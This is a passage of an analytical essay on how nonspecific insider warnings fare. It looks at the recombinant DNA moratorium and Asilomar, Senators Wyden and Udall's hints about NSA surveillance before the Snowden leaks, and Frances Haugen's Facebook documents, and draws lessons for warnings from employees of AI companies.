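Directors and officials, unlike the general public, can order an investigation. For *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations by Audit Committee Members* (2011), Hunton and Rose ran an experiment with serving members of audit committees, the groups of company directors that oversee the accounts. US law requires these committees at listed companies to provide a channel for anonymous complaints. The members found anonymous allegations less credible than those from a named accuser, and allocated fewer resources to investigating them. They were also less willing to investigate when an allegation threatened their own reputations.

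Unlike an anonymous whistleblower, an insider who resigns publicly and gives a nonspecific warning is named but leaves out the evidence. The allegations also concerned a company's accounts, which the directors had the power to examine. Legislators who hear that an AI company is taking grave risks may have no right to see its records, so even if they believe the warning, they may first have to pass a law that gives someone the power to inspect them.

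## Recombinant DNA: scientists who warned of hazards they could not demonstrate

Legislators faced this problem in the 1970s, when molecular biologists warned that some of their own experiments might be dangerous. Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Researchers usually put it into bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so the biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or genes from a tumour virus.

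In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, a microbiologist there telephoned Berg to object, although nobody had seen such a hybrid cause harm. Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on such hazards, in January 1973, to Mertz's plan. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the experts at that meeting found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed caused cancer in people. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, during much of the controversy that followed.

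### Two letters

In June 1973 researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a newly isolated enzyme made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. Those still there on the last morning voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote in a draft letter to the Academy that "certain of these hybrid molecules are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. They didn't specify which molecules, what illness they might cause or how likely it was. They asked only for a committee to study the problem. In the version that *Science* printed that September, they wrote more tentatively that some hybrids might prove hazardous.

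This nonspecific warning had some effect on other scientists. Kornberg (1974), a biochemist at the University of Leicester, told Berg that the letter had impressed him so much that he had brought it to two committees' attention. The Spectator (1973) also reported the warning in Britain, but the general public took little notice, according to a history quoted in Peterson (1996), *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

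The committee's own letter appeared in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Their request, however, was exact. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria, that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
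- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed", despite protests. A biologist could tell whether the request covered a planned experiment, and colleagues could see from published work whether anyone had ignored it. The signatories were also giving up experiments of their own, which signaled that they were sincere. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had not signed, pledged to stop Type 1 work he was already doing.

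The 1973 and 1974 letters came from the same small field and were about equally vague about the harm, so the difference in response suggests that an exact request helps. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second letter had eleven eminent signatories and the Academy's endorsement, and the technique had advanced in the meantime. Making the request exact also meant that small errors in its wording mattered. *Nature* dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, and Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on gut infections, objected to what seemed to be a ban on research he had done for years.

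### Asilomar and the containment levels

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. This is the meeting that some later statements about AI cite as a model. Its conclusions appeared in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The organisers wrote that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms. They nevertheless recommended that most work resume, at one of four levels of containment:

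| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism, but probably not one that is more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Might create something with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened host bacteria |
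| High | Might create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

Scientists were to put off some experiments entirely, including any that used more than 10 litres of a culture able to make harmful products. The organisers' general reason for being stricter about large-scale work was that it "would seem to be riskier". The levels and limits were exact instructions for laboratories, but the people who set them had almost no data and relied on judgement. Fredrickson wrote that one working group had assigned its containment conditions arbitrarily.

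At Asilomar, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the halt without the detailed restrictions that one panel had proposed. Maxine Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. In the final vote, only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen, who had also signed the letter, protested that he had not seen the final wording.

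The participants had a reason to agree besides the danger itself, which makes their large majority weaker evidence that the danger was real. The evening before, lawyers had told them how courts and government agencies might step in, and Fredrickson recalled that this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had started. The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, with physical containment levels from P1, the least strict, to P4.

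### Cambridge and Congress

That same month the subject reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard had announced plans for a P3 laboratory in a newspaper's classified section, calling it a renovation and not mentioning recombinant DNA. A cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He held hearings at which he asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in a crowded city.

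Scientists could judge the biology for themselves and mainly needed to know what to stop, so the exact rules had done much to make up for the vagueness about harm. The rules did much less for Vellucci's constituents. A resident couldn't tell from the label "P3" how likely anyone was to fall ill, but could see that experts had thought the work risky enough to need special rooms. That was evidence of danger, and assurances that the rooms were safe did not cancel it out.

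Cambridge already had the power to act under public health law. The council took the vague danger seriously enough to stop the research for three months, and it appointed a review board to investigate the details. The board included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required, and the council agreed the next month. The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council allowed experiments up to the P3 level and created a five-member committee to oversee them.

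Congress had no such inquiry of its own to settle the matter. Goodell (1980), a teacher of science writing at MIT, recounted in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that members introduced at least 16 bills in 1977 to regulate the research. Scientists first lobbied for lenient terms and ended up preventing any law. They argued that new evidence showed the danger was much smaller than they had feared. According to its official summary, a conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that the usual laboratory strains of *E. coli* were too weak to spread disease. The scientists also said an experiment led by Cohen showed that the same kind of gene splicing already occurred in nature. Senator Edward Kennedy cited Cohen's data when he withdrew support for his own bill that September.

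These reassurances sounded much easier to check than the original warnings, but legislators were poorly placed to check them. The lobbyists had publicised Cohen's results months before publication, and some respected scientists thought the lobbyists were reading too much into the results. The *New York Times* reported that the Falmouth participants considered the danger of an epidemic "largely nonexistent", but a *Boston Globe* reporter who had been there wrote that the participants wanted more testing. Some members of Congress told Goodell or others that they still thought a law was necessary but had given up because they couldn't pass one. The failure of the bills is therefore poor evidence that Congress had stopped believing in the danger.

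*Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting in December 1977 on relaxing the guidelines. NIH made the first substantial changes at the end of 1978. The organisers of Asilomar had called their risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down with experience. Separate levels made it possible to relax the rules for one kind of experiment while keeping them for another.

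### What happened to public trust

Accounts of the press coverage disagree. Fredrickson remembered the first reports from Asilomar as "generally laudatory", but Time's 1977 cover story *Doomsday* said that newspapers had "erupted with scare headlines". Goodell, who quoted individual articles from several years, found that most science writers at the conference wrote similar accounts and assumed that competent people were handling the safety question. Coverage later balanced risks against benefits, and by 1980 it was largely celebratory. She also cited a study by Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter, which found that by the end of 1977 articles seldom quoted critical scientists directly. Peterson found more positive than negative coverage in three American news magazines from 1973 to 1994.

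Polls are little help in judging the effect on trust. An editorial in *Science* in September 1973 cited a poll on attitudes to institutions and concluded that friends of science had no cause for "hysterical alarm", but most of the public had not yet heard of gene splicing. In a survey by the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), a research agency of Congress, Americans split 46% to 52% over whether people have any business meddling with nature. That question is about values, and nobody asked a comparable one before the controversy, so the answers can't show a change. A later survey for a drug company, described in Agres, *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, found that 39% of people had not heard of genetic engineering at all, despite years of argument among scientists and politicians.

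Public comments suggest that people could believe the scientists were sincere without trusting them to regulate themselves. Time quoted one critic's joke that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". David Hogness, a signatory of the 1974 letter, was splicing random fragments of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria while he chaired the subcommittee drafting the NIH guidelines. Jonathan King of MIT compared this to having the chairman of General Motors write the rules for safety belts.

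### The dispute over the lessons

Scientists kept control of federal oversight, but it is hard to credit their openness alone, because the bills came after they had been open and failed after they had lobbied. The favourable reading is that openness earned them the right to govern their own work. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes the conference as an example of responsible action by scientists entering a new field. Fredrickson thought the scientists had put the freedom they depended on at risk by restricting themselves voluntarily.

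Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake. *Distillations*, a history of science magazine, quotes him as calling the halt "a silly emotional response", and in 1978 he wrote *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. The precautions did hinder some research. After the Cambridge ordinance passed, David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, complained that it prohibited experiments NIH allowed. Harvard researchers had to borrow laboratory space while their own was being built.

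None of the feared hazards had appeared by 1991. The early years without an accident are weak evidence of whether the precautions were needed, because laboratories were following them. The later years, under looser rules, are better evidence that the original fears were exaggerated. Fredrickson argued that neither period should count in judging the conference, since nobody there could have known how things would turn out. By that standard, halting two types of experiment for about seven months seems a small sacrifice for time to think, though restrictions that lasted for years are harder to defend that way.

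Others object that the scientists defined the danger too narrowly. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter to Asilomar demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Goodell found that scientists tended to reduce the issue to immediate health risks and that the press followed them. Yet according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the public often associated the research with older ideas about redesigning human beings, and in 1975 the *New York Times* mentioned the prospect of "armies of obedient slaves". Reassurances about escaped bacteria would not have addressed this concern.

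Some assessments from the conference's fiftieth anniversary support this criticism. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have added to the discussion of that threat. The omission is striking because the international treaty against these weapons came into effect only a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It suggests that a precise warning about one danger can draw attention away from others.

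Scheffler looks at towns around Boston after the national debate had subsided. In 1981 the Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. One of its founders said he would be willing to swallow anything it made. This did not reassure residents, and an alderman asked the scientists how they thought people in Somerville felt "if five years ago this was frightening to people of your background". The company gave up on the site. Once experts have publicly expressed alarm, anyone in their profession who later offers reassurance has to explain what changed, which an offer to swallow the product doesn't do.

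Cambridge's strict rules attracted companies because the rules were settled. When Biogen, another biotechnology firm, was choosing a site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge because "the battle" had already been fought there, while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules on recombinant DNA. Even Vellucci came to support bringing biotechnology companies to the city, though not publicly at first. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that before a 1982 vote on the company's move to Cambridge, Vellucci told him privately that he would "roast" the company at the hearing but wanted it in the city for the jobs and taxes.

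## Secret surveillance: warnings before the documents, 2006 to 2013

Two US senators warned about government surveillance in 2011. They had read the evidence but secrecy rules stopped them from publishing it, whereas the biologists of 1974 had no evidence of harm to give. One insider before the senators and another after them gave the press documents on related programmes, which allows a rough comparison between nonspecific warnings and checkable claims. All the programmes belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government.

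### Mark Klein and Room 641A

On 20 January 2006 Mark Klein, a former technician at the phone company AT&T, brought several documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer there, described the visit in a court declaration. According to E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying*, Klein said that equipment at AT&T could copy customers' traffic and divert it to a locked room that the NSA controlled. Court papers in Justia's *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al* identify the room as Room 641A at 611 Folsom Street, San Francisco. Wired News published Klein's statement, with excerpts from the documents, on 22 May 2006.

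EFF sued AT&T that January. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T* shows that the government moved to intervene in May and filed classified declarations from the heads of national intelligence and the NSA. It argued that the case would expose state secrets. Klein replied in a brief, published by EFF, that the Justice Department had reviewed his documents and chosen not to classify them. The judge let the case continue, but in 2008 Congress gave retroactive immunity to telephone companies that had helped with the surveillance, as Texas Public Radio later reported. The judge dismissed the suit the next year without ruling on whether the copying was legal, although Klein's claim was one that a court could check.

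Klein's documents had no visible effect on public opinion either. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) includes earlier polls on whether it was more important to investigate terrorist threats or to avoid intruding on privacy. In those polls, 30% chose privacy a week before Wired News published the documents, and 32% did so that September. Pew Research Center's *July 2013 Political Survey* (2013) shows that the share who thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties fell from 33% in February 2006 to 26% in August, when British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners. Even evidence that outsiders can check may not change public opinion if few people hear of it or something more frightening happens.

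### What the senators were allowed to say

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, both Democrats, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies and receives classified briefings. Wyden learned in 2007 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records, according to an interview reposted by Democracy Gone Astray (2013). The legal basis was section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 2001. That section let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, with approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The court had accepted that the call records of millions of people with no link to terrorism could count as relevant, an interpretation that few people reading the act would have guessed.

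On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend the Patriot Act for four years, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), from his office, identifies the law, the responsible branch of government and his proposed remedy, but not what the government was doing under the law. He wanted the legal interpretation published and intelligence methods kept secret. He also described four earlier scandals, including a programme under which the NSA and its predecessor had monitored telegrams for 30 years, but added that he was not claiming that any of these activities were still going on.

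Udall came closer to naming the programme that week. *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a news report, quotes him on the government's "unfettered" access to bulk data such as a mobile phone company's records. An outsider interviewed for the report correctly guessed that the secret was a "communication-records dragnet" but could not confirm it, and the Justice Department had told Congress in March about much narrower uses, such as getting hotel and car-rental records. The hints let a specialist form a good hypothesis two years before the documents came out, but they weren't enough for a newspaper to report it as fact.

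The Senate's own rules kept Wyden from saying more on the Senate floor. The executive could not have punished him for it, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate. But a committee rule allows the release of classified information only under section 8 of the 1976 resolution that created the committee, according to Just Security. Under section 8, the committee can vote to publish something, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used this procedure, and Wyden said he had not known it existed, according to Common Dreams (2013). It might not have helped him, since he would have needed a majority and the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported the surveillance.

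In a 2014 speech quoted in *Wyden on CIA, NSA, FISA, electronic surveillance* (Chisholm, 2014), Wyden said he had decided that he could do more by staying in the room for closed debates and asking hard questions. This is a reasonable reply to a sceptic who thinks a really alarmed senator would have broken the rules and accepted the consequences. But it also means that his warning was not a costly signal, because he gave up much less by hinting than he would have by disclosing.

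Secrecy also made the warnings vaguer than the rules required, because someone who doesn't know exactly what is secret has to avoid saying anything close to it. Jennifer Hoelzer (2013), in *Jennifer Hoelzer's Insider's View Of The Administration's Response To NSA Surveillance Leaks*, recalled spending perhaps 1,000 hours as Wyden's spokeswoman trying to raise concerns that he could not explain to her. She had no active security clearance, so she had to leave strategy meetings whenever the talk turned to details.

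### What a listener could work out in 2011

The senators' failure to show their evidence was only a weak sign that they had none, because both sides agreed that the classified material existed. In an October 2011 letter described by KPCW, the Justice Department told the senators that Congress had known in detail about the classified uses of section 215 and had renewed it anyway. Michigan Public (2012) reported that the department also denied relying on "secret law", arguing that the surveillance court reviewed its requests. A listener could therefore be nearly certain that the government had a classified interpretation of the law, without knowing whether it was shocking.

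On that second point, the reaction of other senators was informative. Members of the committee had access to the same material and could have repeated the vague warning without breaking any rule, but most did not. In the *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (Congressional Record, 2011), Feinstein called the senators' point "serious and important" but defended the powers as useful against terrorism. Her disagreement was some evidence that a well-informed person could look at the programme and approve of it, as about half the public would do in 2013, but it was no evidence against the programme's existence.

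### Lost votes and a false answer

Wyden and Udall had proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the interpretation, but withdrew it in return for a closed hearing and the prospect of a later vote. The Senate then extended the act by 72 votes to 23 and the House by 250 to 153, according to a news report reposted by Freethought Manifesto (2011).

They did somewhat better in December 2012, when Congress renewed the 2008 surveillance law, which mainly covered foreigners' communications but also covered some of Americans'. Wyden's amendment to have the government estimate how many Americans the law had affected lost by 43 votes to 52, and one by Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, to disclose important rulings of the secret court lost by 37 to 54, according to a report preserved by News Sniffer. The renewal passed by 73 to 23, according to Reason's *Forget the Fourth*. At least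 20 senators therefore supported Wyden's estimate without voting against the renewal. The unexplained warnings seem to have won more support for finding out about the surveillance than for stopping it.

Wyden next tried to get an official to state the facts. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden told WIRED (2014) that he had spent months preparing the question. He sent it to Clapper's office a day ahead and afterwards offered it a chance to amend the answer, according to his office's *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013).

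Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* points out that the committee as a whole also let the answer stand. *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) observes that the exchange became famous only after the leaks. It mattered because Clapper, unlike Wyden, had made a definite statement that anyone with the right document could refute.

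### After June 2013

That June, newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA. One of the first was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls.

The public was less stunned and angry than Wyden had predicted. In Pew Research Center's poll of 6–9 June, 56% called the tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41% unacceptable. Only 27% were following the news very closely, compared with 33% in 2006, when the press first reported that the NSA was collecting millions of phone records. In July, according to Pew's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013), 50% approved of the government's data collection and 44% disapproved.

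On questions that pollsters asked both before and after the leaks, answers did move towards privacy. The figures below come from Pew Research Center, *Balancing act* (Tompson, Agiesta and Benz, 2013) and Hot Air's *Poll* (2015), which reported the later results on the choice between privacy and investigation.

| Share of Americans who | Before the leaks | After the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties | 32% (October 2010) | 47% (July 2013), 44% (late 2013) |
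| Put avoiding intrusion on privacy above investigating terrorist threats | 26% (November 2010) | 34% (June 2013), 39% (later in 2013), 32% (January 2015) |
| Opposed listening to US phone calls without a warrant | 65% (2011) | 71% (2013) |
| Opposed reading emails sent within the US without a warrant | 55% (2011) | 62% (2013) |
| Opposed monitoring Americans' internet searches without a warrant | 37% (2011) | 50% (2013) |

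Much of the 15-point rise in the first row may have happened before Snowden's leaks. Pew did not ask that question between October 2010 and July 2013, but the *Washington Post* asked a similar one in April 2013, after the Boston Marathon bombing and before the leaks. The share more worried that the government would go too far in investigating terrorism was 48%, up from 27% in January 2010, according to Grendel Report (2013). Pew's figures were 27% in January 2010 and 47% in July 2013. The two questions differ, however, and the *Post* interviewed only 588 people.

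Other polls that April had similar results. EPIC's *Polls Show Little Support for Expanding Government Surveillance* (2013) reports a Fox News poll in which more people said they were unwilling than willing to give up some personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism, for the first time since before the 2001 attacks. Lawfare's *Post-Boston Polls Find Americans Increasingly Unwilling To Trade Freedom for Security* suggests that people had grown used to the threat or tired of the restrictions.

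Between January 2006, under President Bush, and June 2013, under President Obama, the share of Republicans who found NSA surveillance acceptable fell from 75% to 52%, while among Democrats it rose from 37% to 64%. The two polls described different programmes, and the programme in the 2006 poll involved listening to calls without court approval. Even so, party loyalty seems to have led many people to judge the president as much as the surveillance.

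The documents probably affected opinion, but the effect was modest and partly temporary. By January 2015, two weeks after a terrorist attack in Paris, the share putting privacy first had returned to its January 2006 level. The legal scholar Orin Kerr wrote at The Volokh Conspiracy that the leaks had caused no major shift in opinion, but that this probably did not matter for Snowden's goals.

Two court cases support Kerr's second point. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. The Verizon order solved this problem for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records.

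Congress also acted, but slowly. In July 2013 the House narrowly rejected a proposal to cut back the phone records programme. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under section 215. The phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using specific search terms. The act also required the government to release significant opinions of the secret court, at least in summary, much as Merkley had proposed in 2012. Legislators were under pressure from Snowden's documents, but they also had to vote because the four-year extension of 2011 was running out.

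### What the vague warnings achieved

There is no good evidence that the senators changed public opinion before June 2013. Pollsters did not ask about their warnings, and the *Washington Post*, as summarised in the Benton Institute's *With NSA revelations, Sen. Ron Wyden's vague warnings about privacy finally become clear*, described their speeches as "dire but vague" and often ignored. Opinion shifted towards civil liberties during the period when they were giving these warnings, but many other things could explain the shift. The senators deserve little credit for it without some sign that ordinary people had heard them.

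Their influence on specialists is easier to trace. In the months after Wyden's speech, the ACLU and the *New York Times* each sued for documents on how the government interpreted section 215. The senators wrote to the attorney general about these lawsuits in March 2012. In the passage quoted by the ACLU, they pointed to classified surveillance court opinions whose existence officials had already acknowledged. Michigan Public reported that the Justice Department had by then told the ACLU it held two legal memos on the provision. A vague warning had helped litigators identify which documents to request, but it couldn't make the government release them. The ACLU was still arguing for access to the court's opinions after Snowden's leaks.

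The warnings also helped reporters explain why the documents mattered. Once the Verizon order was public, reporters could compare it with two years of speeches and Clapper's denial. Without Wyden's question, the order would have revealed a surveillance programme, but not that Clapper had made a false statement to Congress about it.

Mother Jones (2013) argued that documented details made a big difference to the debate, even though people already knew about the surveillance in broad terms. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the details, because Snowden's documents also brought months of heavy coverage, the story of a fugitive and official confirmation that the programme existed. Klein also provided details, but they received far less coverage and no such confirmation, and polls barely changed. This suggests that publicity and confirmation accounted for much of the difference, although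 Klein described one company's equipment and Snowden revealed programmes that affected most of the country.

Whether being right made the senators more credible depended on who was listening. In July 2013 Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) argued that their record was a reason to heed their new hints. The reasoning is sound, since the leaks had shown that they did not raise an alarm over nothing. But the outlet was already sympathetic, and no poll measured whether the wider public trusted them more. Techdirt's *Former NSA Lawyers Attack Senator Wyden For Hinting At NSA Surveillance Excesses* (2013) noted with some surprise that former NSA lawyers attacked Wyden even after the leaks had confirmed his hints. In *Dishonor in High Places*, Joel Brenner (2013) accused him of "sandbagging" Clapper with a question about a programme that Wyden had long known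 about. This criticism assumes that Wyden knew the facts. His forecast of the public's anger had been less accurate, so a listener had good reason to trust his next hint about what the government was doing, but less reason to trust his predictions of how Americans would react.

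## Facebook in 2021: an insider who brought documents

Insiders also gave general warnings about Facebook several years before someone produced documents. In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that the founders had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology, and wondered aloud what the site was doing to children's brains. The same month Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led user growth at Facebook, told an audience at Stanford that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that social media was tearing society apart.

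Neither man offered evidence that an outsider could check. Both had made fortunes from Facebook, so their regret seemed to go against their own interests, but they had left years earlier and risked little by speaking. Facebook replied that Palihapitiya had not worked there for over six years, and within days he wrote that he believed the company was a force for good. The remarks do not appear to have hurt Facebook's reputation. *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America* (Piacenza, 2021) dates the start of the brand's slump to March 2018, when the press reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Until then, only 18% of Americans had an unfavourable view of the company.

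### What Frances Haugen copied

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation and then on counter-espionage. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material. In an interview for CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said she realised she needed to take enough "that no one can question that this is real".

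The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. The complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors about harm, because causing harm does not in itself break securities law. Her lawyer said federal law protected her from lawsuits for reporting this way. That protection may not help an AI employee whose concern involves no breach of existing law.

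Congress received copies without the names of users and junior staff (Los Angeles Times, *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?*, 2021). On 25 October, a consortium of 17 American news organisations began publishing articles based on the documents (The Columbian, *Just what are the Facebook Papers, anyway?*). One journalist in the consortium argued that the public deserved to read the documents too, not just a few dozen reporters (Nieman Lab, *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it*, 2021). At that stage, most people depended on something close to *private verification*, in which a trusted third party sees withheld evidence in confidence and reports publicly whether it is sound.

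Haugen's own claims ranged from very general to exact. In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) told senators that Facebook "chooses profit over safety every day", a claim that no single document could prove or refute. She also said that the company had misled the public about its own research, which anyone who had the research could check by comparing it with the company's public statements. In one of the clearest contradictions, Facebook's executives had said that the same rules applied to everyone, but an internal report on a programme called XCheck said of a select few users, "we are not enforcing our policies and standards".

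Her claim about hate speech was harder to settle. Facebook had told the public that it proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified, while internal estimates put removals at 3–5% of all hate speech. Both could be true. If users post 1,000 hateful items, and the company identifies 40 and removes 37 before anyone complains, it has proactively removed over 90% of what it identified but under 4% of the total. Just Security's *SEC complaints fallout from the Facebook Files part 3* noted that readers of the complaint had trouble comparing such figures because the underlying documents were not yet public.

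### One in three teenage girls

The best-known document was a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted it in the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 September. Researchers at Facebook, which owned Instagram, had spent three years studying how the app affected young users.

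In the 2019 study, Facebook's researchers asked each user whether they had experienced each of six problems, picked at random from a longer list, in the past 30 days. Those who said yes to any could then get follow-up questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The "one in three" was therefore a share of the girls who had reported a body image problem and answered the follow-up. If half of all girls had such a problem, for example, the slide's figure would mean about one girl in six.

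Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the company's annotated copy of the slides, added that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries had answered the question about body image. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The company also pointed out that girls' opinions about how Instagram affected them could not establish its actual effects.

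Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, gave the company's main reply. She was its head of research, and she published these answers from girls who said they had the problem in question:

| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About 1 in 3 |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
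| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, more girls said that Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Raychoudhury complained that the *Journal* had not made clear that "one in three" referred only to girls who had the problem. The newspaper did describe the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues", but a hurried reader could miss this, and the headline called Instagram "toxic for teen girls" in general. Later coverage tended to drop the qualification. CBS News and Just Security both gave the figure without it when they summarised Haugen's complaint to the SEC.

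In Facebook's reply, Raychoudhury wrote that the slide showed Instagram "helps many teens", but a survey that cannot show that Instagram harms girls also cannot show a benefit. The company also called the causal language in the title of one of its own researchers' slides "myopic".

Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*, by a researcher who thought social media might do some harm, concluded that Facebook's studies were not a "smoking gun". This seems right about the harm, but the slides are much better evidence of what staff had told the company. Its researchers had cited their work in a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In March 2021 he told Congress that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the internal research, and Facebook sent a six-page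 letter that included none of it.

About six weeks after refusing, the company gave Congress two sets of slides and published them with its comments. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* responded by publishing six sets. Facebook had been able to dismiss Palihapitiya by saying he was out of date, but it was hard to dispute a particular slide without releasing it. The release exposed the company's earlier silence, and it also let outsiders see that the evidence was weak because the sample was so small. Facebook also had 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people, matched with records of how they used Instagram, which would have been more useful for studying the harm. Haugen asked Congress to give independent researchers full access to the company's data.

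Facebook released the slides and paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13 before Haugen identified herself as the leaker on 3 October. Company directors in Hunton and Rose's experiment found anonymous allegations less credible, but documents that the company accepts as genuine seem to make the accuser's name matter less. Her decision to go public still helped the story. Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021) described her complaints as largely familiar, but said that they gained "specificity and depth" from her standing as a former employee.

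### Trust and support for regulation

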